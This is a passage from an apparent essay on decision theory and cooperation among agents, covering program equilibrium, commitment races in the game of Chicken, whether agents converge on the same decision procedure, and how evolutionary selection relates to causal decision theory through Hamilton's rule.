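But making code visible doesn't necessarily lead everyone to use the same program. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and programs that cooperate only with exact copies will defect against equally cooperative programs written differently. Suppose 60% of a population uses one such program and 40% uses another. With the same payoffs as before, the larger group averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 and the smaller averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. The larger group grows until everyone uses its program. If the shares were reversed, everyone would end up with the other program, which is just as good.

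More tolerant programs reduce this dependence on the starting point. One such program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that two programs of this kind, given enough computing power, will each find a proof and cooperate, even if their code differs. But such a program will also cooperate with programs that cooperate with everybody, whereas a more ruthless program would exploit them by defecting.

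Agents can rarely read one another's code in full. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium (2023)*, players see only a measure of how much their policies differ, and this can be enough for cooperation. Agents may also infer how others think from what they do. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind (2025)* reports that an agent that does this outcompetes earlier, simpler strategies in an evolutionary contest. This agent cooperates when games are repeated, or when others can observe how it behaved in one-off games. These conditions give even a selfish CDT agent a reason to cooperate, so the result is not evidence for a rival to CDT.

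### Commitment races

Being predictable can also lead to conflict. In Chicken, if only one driver swerves, she gets −1 and the other gets 0. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. If Alice visibly commits to driving straight before Bob commits to anything, Bob does best to swerve. The same is true with the roles reversed, so each wants to commit first. They crash if both commit to driving straight before either notices the other's commitment.

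To see how tempting it is to commit blindly, suppose that two uncommitted drivers would toss a coin to decide who swerves, so that each would expect −0.5. If p is the probability that Bob has already committed, Alice compares:

commit without looking: −10p

look first: −p − 0.5 × (1 − p)

Committing blindly is better for a driver if the chance that the other driver has committed is below about 5%. If each driver puts that chance at 3%, both commit and they crash.

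Agents who can predict each other don't need to see a commitment to respond to it. If Alice thinks carefully about Bob in a game of chicken, she may work out that he will drive straight, and then her best response is to swerve. She might therefore prefer to commit before thinking about him at all. Wei Dai describes this as a commitment race that extends into "logical time", meaning the order in which agents work things out rather than the order in which events happen.

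Such races are a problem for the idea that reflection leads to agreement, because they reward agents for fixing their policies before they have reflected. An agent may know that more thought would improve her policy and still expect to lose by waiting. Updatelessness doesn't solve this, because an updateless agent still has to choose how much to work out before she fixes her policy, and it isn't clear how she should choose.

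### Whether expecting convergence helps

If Alice and Bob knew that they followed the same procedure and were in the same position, Alice could reason that if she committed blindly, Bob would too. She would then expect −10 from committing and −0.5 from looking first, so neither driver would commit. Some people hope that highly capable agents will coordinate like this by default, because each will expect the others to have reached the same decision procedure.

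Expecting others to follow the same theory helps only agents who already take into account the connection between their own choices and those of others. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, suppose an updateless agent thinks her partner's choice mirrors hers with probability q, and expects the partner to defect otherwise. She cooperates if q is more than 1/3. A CDT agent defects even if she is certain that everyone follows the same theory, so if all agents converged on CDT and knew it, they would all defect.

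The expectation also has to be accurate. If updateless agents believed that half the population was like them when the true share was 20%, they would cooperate and average 0.6 instead of the 1 they could get by defecting. Philosophers who know one another's arguments well still disagree about Newcomb's problem, which is a reason not to assume that a stranger has reached the same view.

Agents who share a procedure may still fail to coordinate when they start with different information or want different things. For example, two updateless agents who must agree on how to divide $100 will get nothing if one has adopted a policy of refusing less than $60 and the other a policy of refusing less than $50. Each policy might have been the best one given its owner's prior about how other people bargain.

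### Being selected and being correct

A procedure could win all these contests without being correct. Skyrms observes that different social contracts have evolved in different circumstances, that existing ones are "not altogether admirable", and that we can try to change them. The people at the lake evolve to be spiteful, although they would all get higher payoffs if none of them were. Selection also favors procedures that spread, even if they don't give their followers what they want. Someone who cares about her friends but not about the number of her successors or imitators has no reason to adopt a procedure just because it would increase that number.

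A realist can therefore accept that the correct criterion might die out. Anyone who thinks the correct theory is the one that does best must specify the population, because CDT agents outperform updateless agents when they can go undetected among them, but not when agents mostly interact with their own kind.

The causalist's answer to "Why ain'cha rich?" applies to evolution as well. When cooperating gives a partner a benefit of b = 3 at a cost of c = 1, and relatedness is r = 1/2, cooperators in an evenly split population average 1.25 and defectors 0.75. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, imagine an experiment that turns a randomly chosen defector into a cooperator and leaves her partner unchanged. Here the change would lower her payoff by 1, even though cooperators are spreading. An evidentialist can point to the cooperators' higher average, while a causalist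 can reply that they do better only because they are more often paired with other cooperators.

Biologists can extend Hamilton's rule to cases where cooperators achieve more together, but they then have to define the cost of cooperating statistically. Okasha and Martens show that this statistical cost can differ, even in sign, from the effect of turning a defector into a cooperator. Suppose two cooperators who are paired each get an extra 2.4 in the evenly split population. Turning a defector into a cooperator then lowers her payoff by 0.4 on average, because only a quarter of defectors have a cooperating partner. The statistical formula gives cooperating a direct gain of 0.2. It correctly predicts which type will spread, but it doesn't measure what an agent's cooperation causes.

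*Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* contrasts two mathematically equivalent ways of modelling altruism. The inclusive fitness approach tracks how an agent's act affects herself and her relatives, while the direct fitness approach tracks how her own success depends on her genes and her partners' genes. The paper compares the structure of the inclusive fitness approach to that of causal decision theory. It argues that only this approach separates the causes properly, and that the causal meaning of the direct fitness approach is ambiguous. Biologists will make the same predictions about which behaviour evolves whichever approach they use, so they can't settle that argument by observing which agents survive.
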